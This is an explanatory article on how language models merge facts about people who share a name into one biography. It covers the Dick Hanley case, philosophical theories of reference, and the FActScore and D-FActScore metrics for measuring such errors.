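# Conflation of namesakes and similar entities in model-generated biographies

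## How one name can produce one biography of two people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the written summaries that search engines place above their links, sometimes combine facts about two or more entities and present them as facts about one. An entity is a particular person, place, organization or thing. Namesakes are distinct entities with the same or nearly the same name, and conflation is the error of treating them as one. It differs from an ordinary factual mistake because every statement in the account may be true of one of the entities, even though the account as a whole doesn't describe any of them.

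In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave Llama-2-13b-chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but they belong to two different Dick Hanleys. Richard Dennis Hanley, born in 1936, swam for the University of Michigan and won a silver medal in the 4×200-metre freestyle relay at the 1956 Olympics. Richard Edgar Hanley, who died in 1970, played quarterback for Washington State and coached football, most prominently at Northwestern University from 1927 to 1934.

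| | The swimmer | The football coach | The generated paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 19 February 1936, Evanston, Illinois | 19 November 1894, Cloquet, Minnesota | 1936 |
| Death | 11 May 2022, Skokie, Illinois | 16 December 1970, Palo Alto, California | 1970 |

The paragraph combines the swimmer's birth year, 1936, with the coach's death year, 1970. By 1936 the coach was already past forty and had left Northwestern. The swimmer was 34 in December 1970 and lived another half-century. *Dick Hanley*, his entry in the Olympic athlete database Olympedia, gives the same dates for him as Wikipedia. Every other statement in the paragraph is also supported by one man's page or the other's.

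A reader cannot tell from the biography that it combines two people. The dates are compatible, since a man born in 1936 could swim at the Olympics at twenty and die at thirty-four, and the same name appears throughout. If the biography had instead combined the coach's birth with the swimmer's death, the man would have lived to 127, and someone would have checked. Looking up the death alone may not reveal the error either, because Wikipedia has a page on a Dick Hanley who did die in 1970.

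That paragraph was not an isolated case. Chiang and Lee hired three freelance fact-checkers to read 100 biographies that the same model had written for names shared by several people. The fact-checkers first had to ignore anything they already knew and count the people each biography appeared to describe, and the average was 1.0. They then traced the separate facts to Wikipedia pages and found that each biography described 1.7 people on average.

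### What the model has to go on

A language model is a very large mathematical function that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. To produce a biography, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again, until the paragraph is done. Because Chiang and Lee let the program pick at random, a second request for a biography of Dick Hanley might have produced a different paragraph, perhaps a correct one. One example therefore cannot show how often a model conflates people.

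A language model's probabilities come from training, which runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next more probable. Training also stores facts in the weights as a by-product. After enough sentences about Einstein's birth, for example, "Germany" becomes a likely continuation of "Einstein was born in". Producing a fact stored in the weights is usually called recall, and answering from recall alone, without any documents to consult, is called closed-book answering.

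In a closed-book biography, the name is often the only thing that identifies the person. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used the request "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, which has become a standard test. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) still uses it, with a short biography of Albert Einstein as an example for the model. Einstein's name is enough to identify him, but Dick Hanley is the name of both a swimmer and a coach, and training sentences about each affect what the model is likely to write after the name. A model might start with the swimmer's birth and then, when it comes to the date of death, give the one that training most strongly tied to "Dick Hanley died", which could be the coach's.

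More text around the name can prevent this. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined how Llama-2 7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the Hanley case, represents mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state. Such models process text in successive layers. The internal representations of the two Georgias were mixed together at the start, but the surrounding words had clearly separated them by layer 8. The model can therefore tell namesakes apart, at least when they are as well documented as these two, but a request that consists only of a name gives it almost no context for doing so.

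Newer models still have this problem because it comes from their training text. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) try to record in structured form what OpenAI's GPT-5.1 can recall. They call the problem structural because training text contains names without stable identifiers for the things they refer to. "Munich", for example, is both a city and a 2005 film by Steven Spielberg. A request for facts about "Munich" does not specify which is meant, so they include a short description with the name in every request. Their argument about how models learn implies that more training text alone will not remove the ambiguity, even in a larger model, but it gives no rate at which GPT-5.1 merges people in ordinary use.

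### When a search supplies the facts

The Hanley paragraph came from a different process, retrieval-augmented generation. A program first searches a collection of documents (document retrieval) and adds the best matches to the request in the model's input. The model then continues from that longer text. This is useful because the answer can rest on a page that somebody can inspect rather than on the model's recall. AI search products work in broadly this way.

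Chiang and Lee used a search program to find the five passages closest to each biography request in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, already split into 100-word passages. They told the model to use only those passages and warned it that some might be irrelevant. Namesakes can be mixed up during either the search or the writing. The search works from the name, so it has no basis for choosing among people who share it. Chiang and Lee estimated that the five passages covered an average of 2.2 people with the requested name.

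Giving a model passages about several people with the same name does not by itself make it conflate them. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT received passages chosen in the same way and mostly wrote a separate short biography for each person. Readers counted an average of 2.2 individuals per text, and the facts came from 2.3. In the Hanley case, the error arose during writing, even though the passage headings carried the labels Wikipedia uses to tell the two men apart, which Chiang and Lee had deliberately left in. A model that produces one word after another has no built-in step that checks whether the date of death comes from the same page as the date of birth. The model failed at binding, which means attaching each attribute to the right entity.

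The swimmer's lack of a death date may explain why the paragraph went wrong where it did. He was still alive in December 2018, so no passage could have contained a date for his death. Of the two Dick Hanleys, only the coach had a death date in that copy of Wikipedia. Biographies in the training text very commonly follow a birth year with a death year, and a model that has learned this pattern will tend to complete it with whatever date is available. This is conjecture about a single paragraph, but if it is right, mergers should be more common where one namesake's page lacks a fact that biographies usually include.

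Supplying better documents does not remove the problem. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) point out in *AmbigDocs* that one document rarely discusses two entities with the same name, but a set of search results very often does. For example, a search for the date of "ACL 2024" brings up a music festival in Austin and a conference on computational linguistics. In their main analysis, they skipped the search step and gave models documents already known to contain a valid answer for each namesake, and the models still merged answers in some cases. The two routes to conflation, training and supplied documents, also overlap in practice, because a model given documents still has what it learned in training.

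### Why a name is a poor key

In a database, a key is a value that picks out exactly one record, as a passport number does. People use personal names as keys, but two people can share a name. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a study of how facts enter a model during training, avoids this problem by using an invented population in which every full name is unique. Each person has a birth place, an employer and four other attributes. First and middle names come from a list of 900 and surnames from a list of 1,000, which allows 810 million combinations. This design suits the study's purpose, but it rules out merging two people because they share a name, so the results are not direct evidence about Dick Hanley.

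Shared names are common outside the laboratory. Wikipedia's editors write disambiguation pages, each listing the articles that one name might refer to. Chiang and Lee randomly sampled 500 ambiguous names from these pages and found that each referred to 4.6 people on average. Hu and colleagues extracted a knowledge base of about 1.6 million entities of all kinds from GPT-5.1, and 131,990 of them, about one in twelve, share a label with at least one other entity. The label "Faculty of Law" appears more than 300 times, each time for a different university.

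Human experts also confuse entities with similar names. Min and colleagues examined the cases where two of their fact-checkers had disagreed about the same statement, and attributed about 5 per cent to confusion between two entities, giving the example of Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso.

A disambiguation page lists only people who have articles, and most people who share a name with somebody have none. Chiang and Lee consider a doctoral student in computer science who is absent from Wikipedia. Anyone checking a biography of her might find a LinkedIn profile and several pages of publications under her name, which no editor has sorted, and would first have to work out whether they all belong to one person. Sometimes a link from one page to another settles it. Without one, a search program has even less information than it had for the two Hanleys, whose articles at least had different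 titles. The consequences can also be more serious than a wrong date. Jeffery Battle, for example, sued Microsoft over a Bing summary that had combined him with a namesake who had a criminal conviction.

### Why researchers test models on biographies

Most of the controlled evidence on conflation concerns biographies, partly because people often want them. Chiang and Lee observe that searches for a person's name are common online, so users are likely to make the same requests of a chatbot. Biographies are also easy to break into claims that can be checked, since they consist largely of dates, places, posts and prizes. Min and colleagues add that the variety in people's nationality, profession and fame is useful.

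Their method splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, because a sentence often mixes true and false claims. For example, "Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970" contains three atomic facts: Hanley was a swimmer, he was born in 1936, and he died in 1970. In early 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A text's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source, here Wikipedia, supports. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent over 183 people, ranging from 80 per cent for the most prominent to 16 per cent for the least prominent. The models have long been superseded, but the procedure is still used.

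Splitting a biography into separate statements makes it easy to check, but causes a problem with namesakes. "Hanley died in 1970" is true of one man and false of the other, and the statement alone does not show which man the paragraph was describing. The merged biography therefore scored 100 per cent, which led Chiang and Lee to devise a stricter score, D-FActScore, that checks all the facts about one apparent individual against one person's page.

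The paragraph about Hanley is also hard to describe with the usual vocabulary. Hallucination is the common term for output that reads plausibly but is false or has no support in the model's sources. It includes fabrication, which means stating something found in neither the training data nor the supplied documents. No single statement about Hanley is fabricated in this sense, yet no source contains the man they jointly describe. The model may have picked up the wrong record and taken the swimmer's 1970 death date from another man's page, or it may have invented the swimmer by combining details without ever identifying either man. The remedy depends on which happened. A better search or a fuller name in the request might fix a mix-up of records, but a model that composes people out of whatever fits would need a different kind of fix.

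## What counts as conflation, and whom a merged biography is about

A text conflates two entities when three conditions hold. First, the entities are real and distinct. Second, the text contains at least one fact that is true of the first entity but not the second, and at least one that is true of the second but not the first. Third, a reader with no outside knowledge would take the whole text to be about a single individual.

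Facts that fit both entities do not count towards a merger. Both Dick Hanleys came from the American Midwest and made their names in sport, so a text that said only that would not conflate them. The condition about the reader rests on Chiang and Lee's distinction between an entity, which exists in the world, and an individual, which is a character a reader perceives in a text. When a paragraph opens with a name and carries on with "he", readers perceive one individual. Two fact-checkers who read the same 30 biographies agreed on the number of people in 28 of them, which suggests that readers can apply this test consistently. Chiang and Lee count only people with a Wikipedia page as entities, but the definition here also covers towns, firms and people whom no encyclopedia mentions.

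Most known mergers involve two entities that share a surface name, the string of words a text uses to refer to them. Nearly identical names cause the same problem, as when fact-checkers confused Carlos Alfonso with Carlos J. Alfonso. Entities with quite different names can also merge when a role, a story or a line of business connects them. For example, a summary might attribute a conviction to the court reporter who covered the trial, because his name appears in print beside the crime. A text might also describe Giuseppe Peano as an Italian mathematician who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, when the proof is by Kurt Gödel, who worked in the same field. Putting a fuller name in the request can help with namesakes, but it does little in these cases because the names already differ.

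### Errors that resemble conflation

One of the biographies that Chiang and Lee collected is about John Stewart, a Northern Irish politician born in 1983 who has represented East Antrim in the Northern Ireland Assembly since 2017. All its facts concern one man. If the user wanted a different John Stewart, the answer has the wrong referent, but checking the biography would not reveal the error because it depends on whom the user had in mind. Fame is a poor predictor of which namesake the model will choose. Chiang and Lee found that when the supplied passages covered several people with the name and the model wrote about only one, it chose the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in 45 to 55 per cent of cases.

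An answer can also leave open which namesake it concerns. If someone asks when Dick Hanley was born and the reply is "1936", the reply is true of the swimmer but doesn't identify him. It isn't a merger, because it contains no fact about the coach. Adding "He died in 1970", which is true of the coach, would make it one. *AmbigDocs* also separates merged answers from ambiguous ones in its five categories of answer.

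A paragraph that covers several namesakes isn't a merger either, if the reader can tell where one person stops and the next begins. One of Chiang and Lee's examples describes Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints born in 1838, and then Joseph F. Smith, a Pennsylvania congressman born in 1920, clearly as two different men. Such a paragraph can still contain a merger, for example if it lists one of the church leader's relatives as the congressman's. The test therefore applies to each apparent individual separately.

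### Hard cases

The biographies in Chiang and Lee's study contain 21 atomic facts on average. A biography with twenty facts about the swimmer and one about the coach's death would meet the definition of conflation, although it would be much less mixed than one that drew equally on both men. The number of misplaced facts is a poor measure of harm, since one misplaced death or criminal conviction can matter more than ten misplaced school records.

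A single stray fact also exposes a weakness in the definition. Almost every false statement about a person is true of somebody else, so if a fact only had to fit some real person, almost every error would count as a merger. A made-up birth year of 1936, for example, would be correct for millions of people. Something else has to connect the fact to the other entity, such as a shared name, a shared role, or a passage in the model's input that contains the same words. The name Dick Hanley connects a death on 16 December 1970 to the coach, but a year alone doesn't identify anyone. Closed-book answers have no input passages to inspect, so it will often be impossible to tell whether a stray fact came from a namesake or was made up.

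A model can repeat a conflation that was already in its source. If a local-history website has combined two men and a model summarises the page faithfully, the summary meets all the conditions for conflation, although the model introduced no error. The definition depends on whether the text matches the world, regardless of where the mistake began. Where it began does affect measurement, because anyone who checks the summary against that website will find every fact supported. Chiang and Lee accept that their method needs a source that already keeps distinct people apart.

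Merged texts often contain invented links as well. Chiang and Lee reproduce a biography of John Hemming, a historian and explorer born in Vancouver in 1935, which continues: "Hemming went on to study at Clapham Grammar School before earning a degree" in physics at Magdalen College, Oxford. The school belongs to a second John Hemming and the degree to a third. The words "went on to" and "before" join the three lives into a sequence that nobody lived, which is an invention whether or not the merger itself counts as fabrication. Checking facts separately misses such links, and this paragraph scored 100 per cent on FActScore. False links also occur where no entities have merged, as in Chiang and Lee's example of a sentence that gives the height of Mount Fuji as the reason for the size of Tokyo's population.

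The reverse error treats one person as two. A text might present Samuel Clemens, a riverboat pilot, and Mark Twain, a novelist, as different men. This falls outside the definition of conflation because there is only one entity, but it matters in practice because a model that separates namesakes more aggressively may start to treat a scholar who has published under two surnames as two people.

### Five answers to the question of whom a text is about

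Calling a sentence in a merged biography false assumes that the sentence is about a particular person. Philosophers have several theories of what links a name to the person it refers to, and an invented case shows how much those theories differ.

Suppose three women named Edith Marlow were born in Leeds. A botanist, born in 1920, taught at Durham, collected plants in Nepal, wrote a handbook of mosses and died in 1995. An engineer, born in 1902, designed a footbridge, won a medal for it and died in 1970. A schoolteacher, born in 1915, left almost no public record. The schoolteacher's great-nephew asks a chatbot about her, and the paragraph he receives describes one woman who was born in Leeds in 1902, taught at Durham, collected plants in Nepal, wrote the handbook, designed the footbridge, won the medal and died in 1970.

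Leeds fits all three women. Of the other seven facts, four are true of the engineer and three of the botanist. But one of those four, the year 1902, came from a page about the botanist that misprinted 1920, and it fits the engineer by accident. So four of the seven facts came from sources about the botanist and three from sources about the engineer.

One option is that the paragraph is about the person the user meant. The great-nephew introduced the name, the answer reuses it, and he wants to know whether the facts are true of his great-aunt. Only the fact about Leeds is true of her. However, another user could send the same request with the botanist in mind and receive the same paragraph, and four of the eight facts would then be true, so the truth of the text would depend on its reader. There are also users who have nobody in mind, such as researchers working through a list of names.

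Another option is to treat the biography as being about whoever fits it best. This follows the description theory of names, the standard view until Saul Kripke and others attacked it around 1970, on which a name belongs to whoever satisfies enough of the descriptions that speakers associate with it. The paragraph is then about the engineer and makes three false claims about botany. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a version of the standard objection. Luke has read one short article about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof, and he texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The only substantive thing Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel, so under the best-fit rule his message would be a true statement about Gödel. Nearly everyone hears it as a false statement about Peano. The rule is still useful as a scoring convention, and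 D-FActScore adopts a form of it by checking each apparent individual against the page that supports most of the facts. This scores the text generously.

Kripke's alternative was a chain. Somebody names a person, and later speakers pass the name on, each intending to use it for the same bearer as the speaker before. In a technical sense Kripke even holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there is a separate name for each act of naming, so the three Marlows would have three names that happen to look alike. Chains have trouble with names that move to a new bearer by mistake. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and now refers to the island, although nobody set out to move it. (*Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century and not, as the usual account has it, in the seventeenth.)

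Gareth Evans used this example against the simple chain. In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), he proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, meaning the object the information came from, whether or not the information is correct. Luke's message is therefore about Peano if what he read derives mainly from Peano, and the Marlow paragraph is about the botanist, by four facts to three. The year 1902 is then false of her, whereas on the best-fit rule it was true of the engineer. The margin is small, and counting facts may be the wrong way to measure dominance, since a date of death arguably matters more than a collecting trip.

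Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, responds to mistakes in the network of uses behind a name by stressing that people usually connect a name to its bearer through repeated encounters, not only when they first bestow it. Sainsbury (2025) argues that Evans's views on names need major modification. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, objects that the rule gives odd results when the information has the wrong causal source, as happens when a page about one person contains another person's details.

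The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted the idea to AI in 2021. They proposed that a system can denote whatever object was the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model has just one vector (a list of numbers) for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. They argue that either no single Muhammad dominates the training text, or a famous boxer does, and then the model refers to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. The argument is weaker when the name comes with context, because the surrounding words can separate namesakes inside a model, as they did with the two Georgias. The objection still mostly holds for a request that contains only a name.

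Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) offers a way to avoid choosing between the two women. His example, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is the word "mass" as Newtonians used it. Later physics distinguishes proper mass from relativistic mass. Field holds that no fact settles which of them the Newtonians meant, and that their word partially referred to both. "Edith Marlow" in the merged paragraph would then refer partially to the botanist and partially to the engineer. A natural way to extend this to whole sentences is to call a sentence true if it is true of both women, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither. The claim about Leeds is then true, and the other seven are neither true nor false. A slim majority no longer decides whom the paragraph is about, but the drawback is that "Marlow died in 1970" is no longer a mistake.

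Camp (2002) goes further in *Confusion*, holding that confused thought is neither true nor false, though reasoning with it can still be valid or invalid. He also rejects the common assumption that confusion is a kind of ambiguity. His central example is Fred, who keeps an ant colony and uses the name "Charley" for what he thinks is one big ant but is really two. MacFarlane explains in *The Logic of Confusion* that for Camp even "Charley is an ant" lacks a truth value. By the same reasoning, even the claim that Marlow was born in Leeds would not be true.

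| Statement in the paragraph | Person the user meant (schoolteacher) | Best fit (engineer) | Dominant source (botanist) | Partial reference (botanist and engineer) | Camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Leeds | true | true | true | true | no truth value |
| Born in 1902 | false | true | false | neither | no truth value |
| Durham, Nepal, the moss handbook | false | false | true | neither | no truth value |
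| The footbridge, the medal, death in 1970 | false | true | false | neither | no truth value |
| Wrote the handbook and died in 1970 | false | false | false | false | no truth value |

The last row joins two of the paragraph's facts into one claim, and the four theories of names largely agree about it. No woman called Edith Marlow wrote the handbook and died in 1970, so the claim is false whichever woman the name refers to. It is also false under partial reference, where neither half is false alone. A reader who learns both facts from the paragraph will believe the joined claim, so we can say a merged biography misleads without choosing among the theories.

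Camp's account has trouble with this row. He still wants a standard for judging Fred's arguments, so he imagines two authorities, each of whom takes "Charley" to be a different ant, and combines their answers to simple sentences into four values: yes, no, both yes and no, or no answer. Asked about the handbook, an authority on the botanist would answer yes and an authority on the engineer would answer no. Asked about the death in 1970, they would give the opposite answers, so each fact gets the value "both yes and no". Both authorities would deny the joined claim, but Camp computes the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts, so the joined claim also gets "both yes and no". MacFarlane points out this anomaly and thinks Camp underestimates how serious it is. He tentatively suggests truth relative to a perspective instead, which makes the joined claim false whether the name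 is taken to mean the botanist or the engineer.

On another reading, the name can refer to a different Marlow in each sentence. "Marlow wrote the handbook" is about the botanist and "Marlow died in 1970" is about the engineer, so every sentence counts as true, as it does in a fact-by-fact check. The paragraph would then equivocate by using one name in two senses, though no reader could notice. MacFarlane does not accuse Fred of equivocation because Fred has, in a popular metaphor, one file folder with input from two sources. The charge would fit someone who had two folders and misfiled things. Which description fits a language model is an empirical question about what happens inside it, and the answer may differ between a famous pair of namesakes and an obscure one.

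### Whether a model's words refer to anybody

All five theories were developed for human speakers, and some philosophers doubt that a model's words refer at all. Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's text message about Peano with an ant trail in the sand that happens to form the same sentence. The trail is about nobody, but Luke's message is about Peano, even though Luke knows almost nothing about him, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of experience of the world does not prevent its words from referring, because the words in its training text also have such histories. They do not claim to have proved that models belong to the community, and they leave open whether a model can have even the minimal, unreflective intention a child has to follow the community's usage.

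Mandelkern and Linzen's argument works most smoothly for a name like "Peano", where one history dominates. The history of the name "Edith Marlow" leads back to three women. They concede in a footnote that what a model's words refer to may be highly indeterminate when the model is trained on the writing of many communities, and that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. If they are right about Peano, a merged biography has too many possible subjects, and the name's history alone doesn't determine which one it is about.

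Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only a speaker's intention can settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying bat, and says that a bat is stuck there. It is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone around her takes her to mean the equipment, but what she said seems false because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions, because training rewards predicting the next word, and the same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans with nothing to indicate that its input is language. They conclude that a model's output has no meaning of its own, only an "ersatz meaning" that readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

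If so, the Marlow paragraph is about nobody and contains no falsehoods, but the great-nephew still ends up with false beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye advise readers to choose the interpretation from which they can expect to gain the most knowledge. That would be the engineer, since five of the eight facts are hers, but the great-nephew has never heard of her and thinks he is reading about one woman. This dispute doesn't affect the definition of conflation, which depends on what a reader would take the text to describe, not on what the model meant.

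Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) take an intermediate view, comparing a model with a photocopier, whose copies are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies preserve the meaning of the original, but deny that models do the same. The comparison is most plausible when a model reuses whole sentences, and Chiang and Lee found that Llama-2-13b-chat, which wrote the Hanley paragraph, was good at copying sentences from the passages it received. If copied sentences keep their meaning, "Hanley died in 1970" is still about the coach and true, and the paragraph misleads because it puts that sentence after one about the swimmer's birth, under a name that both men had.

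## Scoring biographies in which every fact is true of someone

Much of the work on measuring errors in generated biographies goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. If A is the list of atomic facts in a text, the score of the text is

FActScore = (1 / |A|) × Σ s(a)

Here |A| is the number of facts, the sum runs over every fact a, and s(a) is 1 if the chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's score is the average over the requests it answered, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate next to the score.

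The formula has three stated assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, restates all three. Chiang and Lee identify another assumption missing from the list, that a text is true if every fact in it is true.

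Shared names also complicate the assumption that the source contains no conflicts. Wikipedia supports both "Joseph F. Smith was born in 1838" and "Joseph F. Smith was born in 1920", because one page is about a church leader and the other about a congressman. A checker given only the sentence has to accept either year.

The damage depends on which pages the checker may use. In Chiang and Lee's comparison, a fact counted as supported if any Wikipedia page supported it. Min and colleagues' automatic checker searches only the page of the person named in the request, so it should reject a date that belongs to a namesake. That rule suits their test because they had identified each person's page beforehand. It can't be applied to a request that gives only the name "Joseph F. Smith". A checker that had the church leader's page would give a fully accurate biography of the congressman a score close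 to zero.

Min and colleagues' own data include such a case. Asked for a biography of John Estes, Perplexity, which combines a search engine with a language model, produced a sentence about William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The annotators marked all four facts in it as irrelevant. The published percentages only work out if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so these four lowered the answer's score as much as four invented facts would have. Nearly a quarter of Perplexity's biographies contained irrelevant sentences, against about 1 per cent for ChatGPT, though not all of these sentences involved similar names.

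Citations do not solve the problem either. Citation recall, a common measure for models that cite their sources, is the share of sentences that the cited passages fully support. A merged biography could cite one man's page for his birth and another man's page for his degree, and every citation would be correct. Chiang and Lee make this point in principle but did not observe it, because the models in their experiment had citation recall of only 55 to 73 per cent. A reader who follows the citations will land on two pages with different titles, but citation recall does not measure this.

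### Checking a whole person at a time

D-FActScore, short for Disambig-FActScore, changes which page the checker consults. The facts in A are first divided into groups A₁, A₂ and so on, one for each individual a reader would perceive in the text. Each group is then matched to one entity, and sᵢ(a) is 1 only if that entity's page supports the fact:

D-FActScore = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ Σ sᵢ(a)

The inner sum runs over the facts in group i and the outer sum over the groups. If the text describes one person and the checker finds the right page, the calculation is the same as Min and colleagues' check against the subject's own page. But here the checker uses the text to find the page, so nobody has to know in advance whom the request was about.

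In the automatic version, a language model performs the steps in order.

1. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, splits the text into atomic facts.
2. The same model sorts the facts into groups, going by the text alone. One of the worked examples in its instructions is a paragraph about four men called Gavin Hamilton, among them a painter born in 1723 and a cricketer born in 1974.
3. The program links each group to the entity whose page supports the largest share of its facts. Trying every page in Wikipedia would take too long, so it tries only the people who appear in the five passages that the search step retrieved.
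4. ChatGPT checks every fact in the group against that one page.

One reasonable way of splitting the John Hemming paragraph gives 17 facts. Thirteen concern the explorer, such as his birth in Vancouver, his work on the Incas and his mother's journalism. One is about Clapham Grammar School, and three are about the degree (arithmetic, physics and Magdalen College). Some Wikipedia page supports each fact, so FActScore is 100 per cent. D-FActScore puts all 17 in one group, because a reader would take them to describe one man. The explorer's page supports the most facts, so the group is linked to him. The four facts about the school and the degree then count as unsupported, and the score is 13 out of 17, or 76 per cent. Chiang and Lee report 71 per cent, so they must have split the text or read the page slightly differently.

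The best-match rule also sets a minimum score for merged biographies. If every fact is true of at least one of N namesakes, one of them must match at least 1/N of the facts, so a paragraph that mixes three men can't score below 33 per cent. A 21-fact biography with one misplaced fact still scores 95 per cent.

### What 500 shared names showed

Chiang and Lee tested the metric on AmbigBio, their sample of 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia. ChatGPT, Llama-2-13b-chat, Llama-2-70b-chat, Vicuna-7b and Tulu-v2-13b-dpo each wrote a biography for every name from the five retrieved passages. All but ChatGPT had weights that anyone could download.

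Human annotators labelled 300 of the paragraphs, 100 each from ChatGPT, Llama-2-13b-chat and Tulu. They counted the people in each paragraph, chose the Wikipedia page for each person, and checked the facts about that person against that page alone. If the page did not support a fact, they looked for it on the other namesakes' pages to distinguish misplaced facts from invented ones.

| Model | Human FActScore | Human D-FActScore | Gap | Automatic FActScore | Automatic D-FActScore | Gap |
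|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 8.9 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 95.8 | 88.5 | 7.3 |

Chiang and Lee interpret the gap between the two scores as a model's tendency to combine facts about different people. With an average of 21 facts per paragraph, the gap amounts to between three and four misplaced facts per biography for Llama and a little over one for ChatGPT.

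These figures may be slightly too high, because a fact about the right person can appear only on another page. For example, Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but his own article doesn't mention that he worked there. Such a fact counts towards FActScore and against D-FActScore, even though the model hasn't confused two people. This could account for part of ChatGPT's gap, since ChatGPT mostly kept namesakes apart.

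The annotators also found merged paragraphs hard to label. When two of them labelled the same paragraph, they agreed on 84 per cent of the facts for ChatGPT and 85 per cent for Tulu, but only 74 per cent for Llama. These figures are based on ten paragraphs per model.

Human labels put the open models Llama and Tulu in opposite orders on the two metrics, with Llama 2.9 points ahead on FActScore and 4.8 points behind on D-FActScore. Llama tended to copy sentences, which kept its separate facts accurate, while Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at telling the people apart. Choosing between them on FActScore alone would therefore favor Llama, even though it merges more people.

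The reversal is less certain than Tulu's lead on D-FActScore. Automatic scoring of the same paragraphs put Tulu ahead on both metrics, by half a point on FActScore. Over all 500 names, the automatic FActScores were almost equal (94.6 for Llama and 94.2 for Tulu), and Tulu again led on D-FActScore, 88.5 to 86.0.

Model size made little difference. Llama-2-70b-chat has more than five times as many weights as the 13b model, but its automatic D-FActScore over the 500 names was only 0.4 points higher, at 86.4. It included facts about more people per paragraph (2.1 against 1.6) but also presented more people as distinct (1.6 against 1.1), so the number it failed to separate stayed the same. Vicuna-7b, the smallest of the five models, scored 87.7, higher than either Llama. All five date from 2023, so the comparison can't show whether size would help current models.

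### Why the automatic scores are higher

The automatic D-FActScores exceed the human ones by 4 to 8 points. The model that sorts facts into groups counted within 0.1 of the human average number of people per paragraph for all three models that wrote the biographies, so it is not the main cause of the gap. Automatic and human scores agreed less closely on individual paragraphs, with a correlation of 0.75 overall and 0.51 for ChatGPT. Chiang and Lee attribute ChatGPT's weak correlation to its scores falling mostly between 90 and 100, where a small change in one label alters how the paragraphs rank.

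The checking step probably explains part of the difference. Min and colleagues found that when ChatGPT acts as the checker, most of its mistakes are accepting unsupported facts. The linking step may also contribute. The program picks whichever page gives the group its highest score, while the annotators were told to identify the central figure of the biography. These can be different people, for example when a paragraph introduces one man but mostly describes another man's career.

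If the human labels are right, the automatic version finds only about half of Llama's misplaced facts. It still ranks the three models in the same order as the annotators did, which is the main reason Chiang and Lee recommend it. Its absolute scores depend on the tools used, so scores from different versions of the pipeline are not comparable. When Chiang and Lee used ChatGPT for the splitting and grouping instead of the GPT-3.5 model, which OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, ChatGPT's own D-FActScore fell from 96.3 to 92.8.

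### Limits of the stricter score

Checking every fact against the page of the most famous person with a given name would be simpler, but it would often have meant using the wrong page. Chiang and Lee had expected models to favour people who appear often in training text, but the models picked the most-viewed namesake only about half the time.

D-FActScore avoids that mistake by scoring a text against whichever person it fits best, so it can't detect that the text describes the wrong person. It can also give a perfect score to a text that presents one scholar as two different people, because both groups of facts can be matched to her page. Chiang and Lee first used a procedure that required each group to match a different person, but they dropped it because it hardly changed the results and slowed the program down.

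The grouping step depends on a judgement about how a reader with no prior knowledge would understand the text. Somebody who knew that the coach was a grown man by 1936 would notice the problem in the Hanley paragraph at once. Assuming a reader without that knowledge makes sense for biographies, since people mostly ask about someone they know little about. But it makes the score depend on how a text will be understood, which is more open to dispute than a date.

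Chiang and Lee tested only biographies, and used Wikipedia both to write and to check them. They expect the procedure to work on other kinds of text. That seems plausible for towns or companies with separate pages, but not for most private individuals, because the linking step needs a list of candidates.

### Making each fact name its subject

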